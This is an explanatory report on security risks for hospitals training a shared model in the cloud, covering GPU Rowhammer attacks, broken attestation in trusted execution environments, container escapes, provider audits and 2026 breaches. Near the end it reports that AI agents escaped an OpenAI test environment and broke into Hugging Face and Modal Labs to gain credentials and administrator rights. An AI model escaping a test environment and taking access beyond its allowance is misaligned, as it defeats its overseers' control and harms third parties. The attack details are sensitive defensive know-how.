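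In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The A6000 is a workstation card that uses GDDR6 memory, and cloud providers also rent it out. They found only eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip reduced the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports a worst-case fall from 80% to 1%. The attacker and victim shared the card through time slicing, so their data could lie in neighbouring rows of memory.

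### From damaged models to control of the machine

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program may use. If a flipped bit changes the right record, the attacker's program can access someone else's memory.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this method to read and write all of an A6000's memory. They stole secret keys from NVIDIA's encryption software and the parameters of a language model. They also altered the code that models run on, which reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero without changing the parameters. The timing attacks didn't achieve theft or sabotage of this kind.

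The attack then spread from the GPU to the host computer. GPUBreach took control of the host with the IOMMU switched on, whereas two other attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, had done so only with it off. The IOMMU stops a GPU from writing to forbidden memory, but the GPU must be able to write to some data that its driver uses. The driver trusted those data, so the researchers could corrupt them to make the driver complete the attack.

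All these attacks needed error-correcting code (ECC) to be off. On these cards, ECC stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit per group and detect, but not repair, two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error elsewhere, and the card then "repairs" the wrong bit and continues running.

Earlier attacks flipped too few bits for two or three to fall in the same ECC group. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that flips 500 to 23,500 times as many. With ECC off, it caused roughly 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte across four GPU models. With ECC on, it caused 94 errors on an A6000 that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that ECC miscorrected without warning.

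Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. The attack caused about one detected error an hour, which Lin and colleagues estimate would put a cloud machine out of action for about five and a half hours a day. They also took control of the host with ECC on. The one silent error let them do this even with the IOMMU on, but the detected errors let them do it only with the IOMMU off.

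| Attack | ECC | IOMMU | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | Off | Not relevant to the result | Damage to another program's model |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | Off | On | All data on the GPU, control of the host |
| GPUThor, detected errors | On | Off | Repeated crashes, control of the host |
| GPUThor, silent error | On | On | Control of the host |

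The last two rows come from a single card with no other tenant. Finding usable errors took about four days, and an attacker might not get that long undisturbed on a busy shared machine. A user without administrator rights, for instance at a university, might have the time.

### NVIDIA's advice and what customers can control

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC. After GPUThor, it also recommended using the IOMMU with ECC, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing how users share GPUs, and choosing data-centre products where security matters most. OSG (2026), a network that pools computing power for researchers, relayed this newer advice in *OSG SEC 2026 08 25*. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

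According to OSG, NVIDIA also advises that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. The IOMMU defeated the other attacks on the host, but GPUBreach and the silent error in GPUThor are evidence against relying on it. Using both protections therefore makes an attack much harder but does not rule it out.

A tenant may not be able to follow this advice. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out cards with ECC off by default, and the provider used in GPUThor did not let customers turn it on. ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which gives providers and customers a reason to leave it off. The hospitals could require the company to confirm both settings before it rents anything. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack code will become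 public on 15 November 2026, so this is fairly urgent for anyone using the affected cards.

Monitoring helps because an attack causes many small errors before it causes one the attacker can use. But GPUThor found that the count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a silent error doesn't trigger the mechanism that retires faulty memory.

### How far this applies to training in data centres

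Every successful Rowhammer attack described here used GDDR6 memory on workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The largest training runs use other hardware. Zhang and colleagues mention a 65-billion-parameter language model trained on 2,048 A100 GPUs, which have high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUThor flipped no bits when tested on one HBM card, the A30, and on several newer or different GDDR cards.

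This is weak evidence that HBM is safe, because the tests covered only one gigabyte of memory on each card and used access patterns designed for other chips. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in an older form of HBM flipped after about 20,000 activations of a neighbouring row, though those tests used special equipment instead of a program on a GPU. The GPUBreach paper reports that a notice from NVIDIA suggests several generations of the company's GPUs may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* notes that cards from those two generations that support error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. Similar correction in ordinary computer memory has not stopped Rowhammer.

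The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which would make it harder for an attacker to crash another customer's training. This wouldn't stop an undetected error, if anyone managed to cause one.

How a project rents its hardware matters as much as the type of memory. An organisation that rents whole servers does not share its GPUs or main memory with other customers, and nearly all these attacks depend on that sharing. GPUBreach mainly covers GPUs attached directly to a host or shared between containers, and leaves out MIG slices and virtual GPUs. As a result, none of the published Rowhammer attacks described here crosses a MIG boundary, although the timing attacks do.

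The hospitals' project is more exposed to these attacks than a large training run because its model is small enough for a slice of a GPU or a cheap workstation card, the setups that researchers have successfully attacked. An attacker would still have to get onto the same machine. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this is possible in public clouds, but laboratory experiments can't show how often anyone tries.

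The effect of a successful attack would depend on whose machine it hit. Suppose a flipped bit changed hospital E's parameter from 0.5 to 32,768 just before the hospital sent its update. Hospital E has a twentieth of the weight in plain averaging, so the error would add about 1,638 to the shared parameter. Using the median or capping updates would prevent this. If the bit flipped on the server after the updates had been combined, no aggregation rule would help, and all five hospitals would receive the damaged model. The first test of the model would probably reveal such a large error, but an attacker who could write to all of the GPU's memory could make a subtler change.

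Secure aggregation would still hide individual updates from an intruder on the server. But it would not protect a hospital that trains on a rented GPU, because the patients' records themselves are in memory, where an intruder could read them unless the hardware encrypts them.

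## Hardware that attests what it runs, and tests of it

Some processors can encrypt a program's memory while the program runs, using a key that never leaves the chip. Whoever controls the operating system, including the cloud provider, then sees only encrypted data. This is called confidential computing, and the protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

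Encryption alone wouldn't help the five hospitals, because the company could put a malicious program inside the protected area. TEEs therefore also provide attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code running on it.

### How the hospitals would check the server

1. The hospitals agree on an aggregation program and read its source code. Each hospital builds the program and calculates its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
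2. The company starts the program in a TEE on a rented machine, and the processor measures the code as it loads.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE. The processor puts the measurement and the public key into a report, which it signs with a key that only the chip holds.
4. Each hospital checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker and that the measurement matches its own.
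5. Only then does the hospital encrypt its update with the program's public key and send it.

The company handles only encrypted updates, but the program inside the TEE can read all five separately. The program can therefore run the median or the trimmed mean, discard an update of −29.7 and release only the combined result. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection unless participants add proofs that take a lot of computation.

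This requires the hospitals to trust the chip's maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, lists the assumptions involved: the silicon has no backdoor, AMD keeps its root keys secret, the firmware of its security processor has no exploitable flaw, and its certificates are authentic.

A valid report also proves only which code the machine loaded. If all five hospitals overlooked a line that copies updates to a log file, every check would still succeed. The report describes only the server, so it cannot show whether hospital E falsified its records before training.

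Encrypted memory can also leak through side channels, because the host can see which parts of memory a program uses even if it can't read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that traces these patterns in Intel's protected virtual machines. AMD considers such techniques known and outside the protections it claims for SEV-SNP, and advises programmers to write code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets.

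### How Google controls what happens to uploaded data

Google's new keyboard system, in which phones upload encrypted training data, relies on hardware attestation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying design. Its central part is the ledger, a program that runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and holds the decryption keys.

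Before uploading anything, a phone downloads the ledger's attestation report and an access policy, which lists every program that may process the data and how many times each may do so. A policy might allow one program to select certain fields and a second to sum the results with differential privacy, with ε at most 1, and allow each program to run once. If the phone accepts both documents, it encrypts its data and binds the policy to the encrypted data. Each processing program runs in its own TEE and must request a key from the ledger. The ledger checks the program's attestation against the policy, releases the key and records the use.

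The ledger counts each use of the data, which stops a server from repeating a round without one hospital and subtracting the totals to work out that hospital's contribution. In the simplest version of the design, an operator who restarts the ledger to erase the count also erases the decryption key, so nobody can read the data again. Larger installations copy the ledger's records to several TEEs and need further protection against someone restoring an old copy.

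Google also signs each approved program and policy and publishes the signatures in a log run by an independent non-profit, so outsiders can inspect every program that a phone could accept. Google could still approve a harmful program, but doing so secretly would be much harder. Phones could also require a signature from an outside auditor. Google's production system did not require one when Eichner and colleagues last revised their paper in March 2025, but five hospitals could easily require a signature from each hospital.

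Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that side channels could reveal the keys or the random noise. Anyone who learned the noise could subtract it and undo the differential privacy. Eichner and colleagues also suggest that organisations could drastically simplify their federations by sending their data to a central TEE and training there. The hospitals would then upload patient records instead of updates.

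### Confidential GPUs and the cost of training on them

Training a large model also requires protection on the GPU. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the GPU starts in a protected state and works with a processor that has its own TEE. Data are encrypted when they travel between the GPU and the processor or between GPUs. A user checks a report from the processor and another from the GPU.

The overhead depends mostly on how much the GPUs communicate. In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU computes a gradient on different examples, and the GPUs pass pieces of their gradients around a ring until all of them have the sum. With *N* GPUs this takes 2(*N* − 1) steps, or six steps for four GPUs and fourteen for eight. At every step, each GPU must encrypt what it sends, then decrypt and verify what it receives.

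In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that using trusted execution environments (TEEs) made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average. Training GPT-2-XL, a language model, was 41.6 times slower. The software was sending many small messages, each of which took extra time to secure. Combining them into larger messages reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to 3.03 times.

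A year later, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an overhead of only 10 to 13% for training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200 GPUs. They switched protection on and off on the same machine, so differences between machines did not affect the result. However, they work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, probably has an interest in a low figure. The two studies used different models and software and divided the work differently, so newer hardware may explain only part of the difference in overhead.

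Based on these results, a run that normally takes ten days would take about eleven days at best, a month with the earlier study's tuned software, and more than a year with its default settings.

Running on attested hardware usually slows a model less when it answers prompts than when it trains. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 1 to 3% with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with unmodified software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that two language models on a single older GPU lost 17.7% and 21.1% of their throughput.

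The hospitals would avoid most of this overhead because their model fits on one GPU, so there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt, and an ordinary processor can combine five updates. None of these studies tested whether the protection works.

### A circuit board between processor and memory

In 2025, one research team broke TEEs with two attacks, WireTap and then TEE.fail, and another team did so with Battering RAM. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the host's software, which TEEs are supposed to withstand.

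WireTap and TEE.fail read the data passing through the board without altering it. The data is encrypted, but server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), SGX on personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that server chips omit this protection so that they can cover up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

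Their attack targets the moment when the machine signs a report. In the signature scheme involved, *d* is the private key, *h* is a fingerprint of the message, and *k* is a secret number that the signer uses once. The signature consists of *r*, which the signer calculates from *k*, and *s*:

$$s=\frac{h+rd}{k}\bmod n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{sk-h}{r}\bmod n$$

Anyone who learns *k* can therefore calculate the key from one signature. With the toy values *n* = 13, *h* = 3, *r* = 2 and *s* = 10, an attacker who discovers that *k* is 5 gets *sk* − *h* = 47. Dividing 47 by *n* leaves a remainder of 8, and dividing 8 by *r* gives the key, 4.

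The signing program processes *k* in small pieces and fetches a table entry for each one. If a piece has four bits, the table has 16 entries. Chuang and colleagues recorded each entry's encrypted form, then watched which entries the program fetched. This revealed *k*, which let them recover an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine.

Battering RAM and DDRop, a 2026 attack, interfere with memory instead of eavesdropping on it. Battering RAM makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. DDR5, the current generation of server memory, prevents this. DDRop works on DDR5 by discarding writes. Its board causes a transmission error and blocks the warning to the processor, so the old contents stay in memory. They still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date.

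De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used this to alter the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. Intel's hardware then signed a report with the false measurement. In the hospitals' case, the company could run a version of the aggregation program that saves every update and, without needing a stolen key, produce a report that matches the agreed program.

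| Attack | Memory | Cost of the board | Protections affected | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Second-hand parts, no price given | Intel SGX | Extracts an attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Can expose SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Extracts an Intel attestation key |
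| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Forges the measurement in a TDX report |

These attacks are quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap obtained its key within 45 minutes, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes three minutes for TEE.fail. The results on AMD chips were narrower. TEE.fail extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine, not AMD's own attestation key. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes DDRop's effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

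### One stolen key can vouch for any machine

An attacker with an extracted key can sign a report for a computer that has no protection. The company could buy a suitable Intel machine, extract the key in its own office, and then run the aggregation program unprotected on any computer, without touching the server that the hospitals think they are using.

The same theft undermines GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, without breaking NVIDIA's hardware. Two test applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection. A hospital that rented a supposedly confidential GPU attested this way would see two valid signatures while the operator read its patients' records.

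Even without a stolen key, a valid attestation report may not show which server will receive the data. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on attested TLS, a protocol for connecting securely to a TEE. An attacker can let the user verify a genuine server, then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

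One remedy is to accept reports only from particular machines. Chuang and colleagues say some projects now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for machines. The hospitals could ask the cloud provider to identify the exact processor and reject reports from any other.

### What the vendors will and won't fix

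Intel said in response to the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access, as it had stated in 2021, and that it would not register the attacks as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies said much the same about DDRop. A software update could not fix the underlying weakness, because the encryption is built into the processor.

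Intel recommended an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop shows that this mode prevents an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of their own. In the default mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues used such tampering to switch on a debugging feature and copy the victim's memory. Since the company starts the aggregation program itself, forgery is the attack the hospitals should worry about.

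Vendors respond differently when an attack needs only software. Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, exploits the start-up of AMD machines. The motherboard's firmware should lock the settings that route memory traffic, but a malicious host can skip this step and divert the writes that set up SEV-SNP's access controls. The chip then reports that protection is active when it isn't. The attack worked every time, gave the host access to protected memory and could forge attestation reports, according to *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* in Tom's Hardware. AMD assumes that a host may be malicious in this way, so it accepted the flaw as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates.

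Hospitals can refuse any server whose report shows old firmware, but this check also depends on keys staying secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. As the title suggests, a machine could then appear up to date when it was not. Even if the machine room is perfectly guarded, trusting a TEE therefore means trusting that nobody has found another such flaw.

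### When the distrusted party owns the machine room

Intel and AMD have a reasonable case if the threat is another tenant or a remote intruder, because neither can plug a circuit board into the machine. *TEE Anchor* makes this point in favour of guarded data centres. But vendors and cloud providers also promote confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the resulting compromise, in which customers do not trust the provider to run the host's software but trust it to look after the hardware.

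That compromise makes sense only if physical tampering is much harder for the company than changing its software. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their design partly because they thought such attacks required great sophistication. A $159 board with published plans weakens this argument considerably, although someone must still get into the data centre and open the right server. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that a rogue technician could do this, someone could plant a board during delivery, or a government could compel access. After one brief visit, the attacker can do the rest through software.

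Attestation protects the hospitals better when the company rents its servers than when it owns them. A company that rents from a large cloud provider controls the program but has no physical access to the machine. The provider has that access but little reason to want the hospitals' updates. As long as the hospitals accept attestation reports only from that provider's processors, the two would have to collude to steal the updates. A company that owns its servers can take as long as it needs to attack them, and attestation gives the hospitals little protection against a determined owner.

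Attestation is weaker still as a check on participants. In principle, hospital E could train inside a TEE and prove to the others that it had run the agreed training program, which would make model poisoning harder. But hospital E owns the machine, controls physical access to it and has as much time as it likes to attack it. The same is true of strangers who contribute their computers to open training projects. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks, where anyone with a valid attestation report can join from anywhere, although the chips' designers had assumed a guarded data centre.

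Confidential computing still makes cheating harder for the machine's owner, who could otherwise just edit a program. If the TEE fails, hospitals that sent only updates face the same risks as in ordinary federated learning, but hospitals that sent patient records have exposed every record they sent.

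## Security audits and recorded break-ins at AI cloud providers

If a provider leaves old software unpatched or a password at its default, an attacker can reach another customer's data without a circuit board or days of Rowhammer. Security testers search for such faults, and their findings prove that a fault existed even if no attacker used it. Break-ins show which faults attackers use, but the public record includes only the break-ins that a victim noticed and disclosed.

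### How one container can take over its host

On NVIDIA hardware, containers usually get access to the host's GPUs through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs a setup program on the host with administrator rights whenever a container starts.

*NVIDIAScape*, by the security company Wiz, describes a flaw in that setup program. The program inherited settings from the container it was preparing, and one of those settings could make it load extra code from the container's own files. A customer could therefore put malicious code in a container, and the host would run it with administrator rights. The attack needed a configuration file of only three lines.

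An attacker with administrator access to a host can read and change everything that runs there, including other customers' containers. If the company running the hospitals' project used the same host, the attacker could copy the hospitals' updates, replace the shared model or rewrite the training program that the server sends out.

The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which manages GPU software across a cluster, up to version 25.3.1. NVIDIA fixed the toolkit in version 1.17.8 in July 2025. A year earlier, Wiz had disclosed a similar flaw in the same toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which also let an attacker take over the whole host. Wiz advises assuming that containers will fail and putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between customers.

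### Faults in working services

Wiz has also tested isolation in services with real customers. It reports that container escapes gave its researchers access to sensitive customer data at Replicate, which hosts AI models, and at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. It cites its earlier research on Hugging Face, a large public library of models and datasets, and on the software company SAP as further evidence that containers alone are a weak barrier.

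A customer's data can also leak to whoever uses the machine next. SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage* describes how Cloudflare returned disk space from deleted containers to a shared pool without wiping it. Researchers at the company Accomplish wrote a little data to a newly assigned block of disk, then read the whole block. They recovered up to 60 kilobytes left by an earlier container, including parts of databases. A model with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each takes up 20 kilobytes, so a leftover block could hold all of it.

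Cloudflare now wipes blocks before reusing them and has cleared the affected disks. It found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

### A test of 25 GPU providers

Wiz and Accomplish chose which services to study, so their findings can't show how common such faults are. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs), ran a broader test. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers, run from April to July 2026.

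The testers compared the installed software with the oldest versions that vendors still consider safe. They also checked how each provider had configured its networks and permissions, and interviewed providers and their customers. The testers looked only for publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. They attacked a second account of their own to prove that one tenant could run code on another's systems.

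That proof came from a provider that ran several customers' containers on the same machines under one installation of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many machines. Some of the software was more than two years out of date. The provider hadn't properly blocked network traffic between customers, and the control service on every machine was reachable from the internet. The testers found three possible ways to steal another customer's credentials or run code on that customer's systems, and got one of them working in an afternoon.

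Another tenant on those machines sold access to language models, so an attacker could have read its users' prompts or changed the answers they received. The provider took a few months and several reminders to fix the faults. vCluster, which makes the software that was supposed to separate the tenants, responded in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored its documentation and explicit recommendations.

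At a second provider, each customer had a dashboard showing its own activity, but the key the dashboard used could retrieve every customer's. The testers could see other customers' GPU usage, project names and the number of requests their models were handling. Those customers included banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The same fault would let an outsider see when the hospitals were training, rather than having to infer it through the timing attacks on hardware.

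In two other clusters, the testers could list machines outside their own account because the providers had misconfigured the keys that divide InfiniBand, the network linking GPU servers. One list contained 532 names and endpoints, and the other contained 80 machines. The second provider also had a single key that gave administrator access to every machine in the cluster. Anyone who stole it could have altered any training run there.

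The container flaw that NVIDIA had fixed in July 2025 was still present at multiple providers. The testers used it to escape from a container and gain administrator rights over the virtual machine it ran on. The virtual machine limited what the flaw alone could do, and the testers didn't try to break out of it.

Renting a whole server avoids most, but not all, of these problems. Many servers contain network cards with their own processor, memory and operating system, and these cards often enforce the separation between tenants. The testers found that a customer could reach the card on at least one machine. Wiping the server's disk doesn't wipe the card, so one customer's changes could remain when the next customer rents the server.

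Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases and don't say how many of the 25 providers had each fault, so a reader can't check the claim of "most" in their title. They name Microsoft's Azure, but only for running an outdated driver, and don't name any provider whose customers they could reach. The hospitals can't use the report to rule out a provider, but they could run SemiAnalysis's free checking tool on a cluster they had already rented.

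The provider whose dashboard exposed the intelligence agency patched the flaw within a week. Others were slow, silent or confrontational, and SemiAnalysis told some providers' customers and investors about the faults. Every provider eventually confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one. In April 2026, a marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a finding from its previous round of tests.

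Providers gave SemiAnalysis these clusters knowing it would rate them, so the clusters may have been in better condition than those ordinary customers receive. However, one provider blamed its missing network keys on the rush to get the machines ready.

### The break-ins of October 2026

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October. These platforms host models, applications or development tools for other businesses. The count later rose to 15, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*.

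The attackers mainly wanted environment variables, the settings in which applications store passwords and access keys. With a stolen key, a thief can run expensive AI models at the victim's expense or sell that access to others.

The break-in at Railway, an application hosting company, most resembled the container escapes that testers had demonstrated. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that Railway prepares several customers' software on one virtual machine. On 20 October, an attacker used a previously unknown flaw to get partly past the isolation there and read a credential on the host. Railway had intended the credential for narrow tasks such as uploading container images, but an internal system accepted it for other requests and gave the attacker a copy of Railway's source code. The attacker found a second mistake in the code, which led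 to a credential that could decrypt customers' environment variables.

Railway removed the attacker on 21 October. By then, the attacker had decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces (1.85% of the total). Thieves later ran up charges of about $740,000. Railway found no evidence that the attacker had downloaded customers' code repositories or opened their databases, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports.

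Other attackers got in by simpler means. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that the blockchain host had left a test dashboard on the internet with its default administrator password. Attackers breached Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, twice. They first used internal credentials, then came through a cloud provider that hosted its servers, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*. NVIDIA didn't explain how intruders had reached Brev, its cloud platform for developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* reports that in November someone used stolen login details to enter Rackspace Spot, a low-cost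 cloud service that Rackspace then decided to close.

| Platform | What attackers took or could have read | Training data, model weights or customers' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI, early October | Stored keys, payment information | Datasets and partly built models in some cases |
| Fireworks AI, 24 October | Tens of thousands of files, including payment information | Datasets and model weights |
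| NVIDIA Brev, 4–20 October | Keys to customers' virtual machines | No evidence that anyone misused the keys; no statement about customers' data or programs |
| Chainstack, 26–31 October | Names, email addresses, password hashes | Chainstack says that nobody modified customers' nodes |
| Rackspace Spot, 17 November | Passwords and keys stored in customers' clusters | Attackers started their own containers inside customers' clusters |

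The break-ins at Fireworks and Rackspace are the most worrying examples for anyone training a model in the cloud. The Fireworks attackers took the two things that a training project most needs to protect. The Rackspace attackers could run programs alongside those of their victims, which might have let them interfere with a training run. Rackspace reported only that they had read secrets and listed machines and storage.

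Federated learning can prevent the kind of data loss Uber had at Fireworks. Uber had given Fireworks access to drivers' personal data, and Inc. Russia reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000 drivers that attackers stole theirs. If Uber had trained on those records itself and sent out only model updates, Fireworks would have had no driver records to lose. The updates could still have leaked some driver data, but the attackers would have had to reconstruct it.

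### How first reports changed

Fireworks' first bulletin reported no evidence that attackers had accessed models, training data or prompts, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). A later investigation found that the attackers had accessed datasets and unfinished models in some accounts.

Uber's data was probably also stolen in that first breach. Inc. Russia links the theft to the second, but da Costa reports in *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor* that Fireworks had already alerted Uber on 9 October.

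Fireworks told partners about the second breach on 2 November, when the attackers were initially thought to have seen only artificial test data. Four days later, it warned that they might have real customer records. By 8 November, it was clear that they had taken conversations between users of Notion, a workspace app, and its AI assistant. This timeline comes from UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Notion had cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted its files from Fireworks' systems on 3 November, before anyone had confirmed that real data was involved.

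The reassuring entries in the table are therefore provisional. "No evidence of access" may mean that investigators checked complete logs and found nothing, or that the logs lacked the information needed to detect access.

Waiting to confirm a breach can also give thieves time to make heavy use of stolen keys. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen business keys and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes of the theft. For days afterwards, the thieves made only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. On the first key, heavy use began after four days and reached about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. A company that replaced its keys on the day of the first warning would have avoided nearly all of these calls. The hospitals could agree in advance that the company must tell them immediately about any suspected breach and replace every key the server uses.

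### From stolen keys to altered software

Most of these attackers stole data and computing power, but one also changed software that other people use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key. According to Inc. Russia, an attacker obtained this key and used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last of the activity on 1 November.

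A federation has a similar weak point, because participants run whatever training program the server sends them. An intruder with the company's publishing credentials could send all five hospitals a program that copied their patient records. No aggregation rule or secure aggregation protocol would stop this, because the theft would happen before the hospitals sent their updates. The hospitals would be safer if they accepted only programs that all five had reviewed and signed.

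Attackers could also reach a federation through public models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face. According to Nanos and colleagues, the agents uploaded a dataset whose accompanying files caused the software that processes uploads to reveal its credentials. Within days, the agents had administrator rights over several clusters. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. If the agents had altered a popular model, any federation that started from it could have inherited the change in its first round.

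The agents also breached Modal Labs, which rents out computing power for AI. Fortune (2026) reports that they got in through a customer's insecure code and that Modal denies any flaw in its own systems. Even good isolation by a provider can't protect a customer from flaws in the customer's own code.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Estimating how likely an attacker is to get inside one of ten federated organisations requires knowing how many comparable organisations were broken into and how many weren't. The list of October incidents includes only some of the break-ins. Railway reported that its breach affected 1.85% of workspaces. Financiarul's *Clienții Railway trebuie să revoce și să înlocuiască cheile de acces* notes that OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, said its breach affected 1.4% of users of its Console service. These percentages measure how far an attack spread within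 a platform, so they don't show how likely a platform was to be attacked.

The organisations that publish such findings also sell related products or research. Wiz, which belongs to Google, sells software for finding vulnerable systems, SemiAnalysis sells research on the companies it tests, and vCluster sells tools for separating tenants. These commercial interests do not make the individual findings false. NVIDIA confirmed and fixed the container flaw, and several victims published their own accounts. But a test that found good isolation everywhere would attract much less attention, so these organisations may be less likely to publish one.

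It's also unclear whether attacks are becoming more common. Several of the October victims described swarms of AI agents, and Railway called its response a "contest of agent speed". Nanos and colleagues looked for a surge in published flaws as AI models became better at finding them, but found no significant change in most of their statistics. However, they counted flaws rather than break-ins, and finished before October.

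### Why a poisoned federation might stay out of the record

None of the break-ins described here involved false updates to a federation's model. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, partly because the victims were hosting companies, whose incident reports wouldn't normally cover what happens inside a customer's federation.

Poisoning is also harder to notice than theft. A stolen AI key can produce an enormous bill, yet even some hosting companies learned about their break-ins from others. Northflank, an application host, acted after a warning from Wiz, according to Infobae, and Rackspace found out from a customer. A backdoor produces no bill and barely changes ordinary test results. If a hospital did see its model getting worse, it might blame a change in its patients.

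Even a victim that discovered the poisoning might not disclose it. Regulators' files contain details of the Uber theft because the attackers took personal data. A poisoned update need not expose anyone's records, so it may not require the same kind of notice, and a federation would have little to gain by announcing that its model had been unreliable.

Suppose attackers had poisoned 50 working federations, each victim had a 10% chance of noticing, and each victim that noticed had a 20% chance of publishing. On average, one case would become public, but there would be a 36% chance that none did. This example uses invented figures to show how a fairly common attack could leave no public trace.

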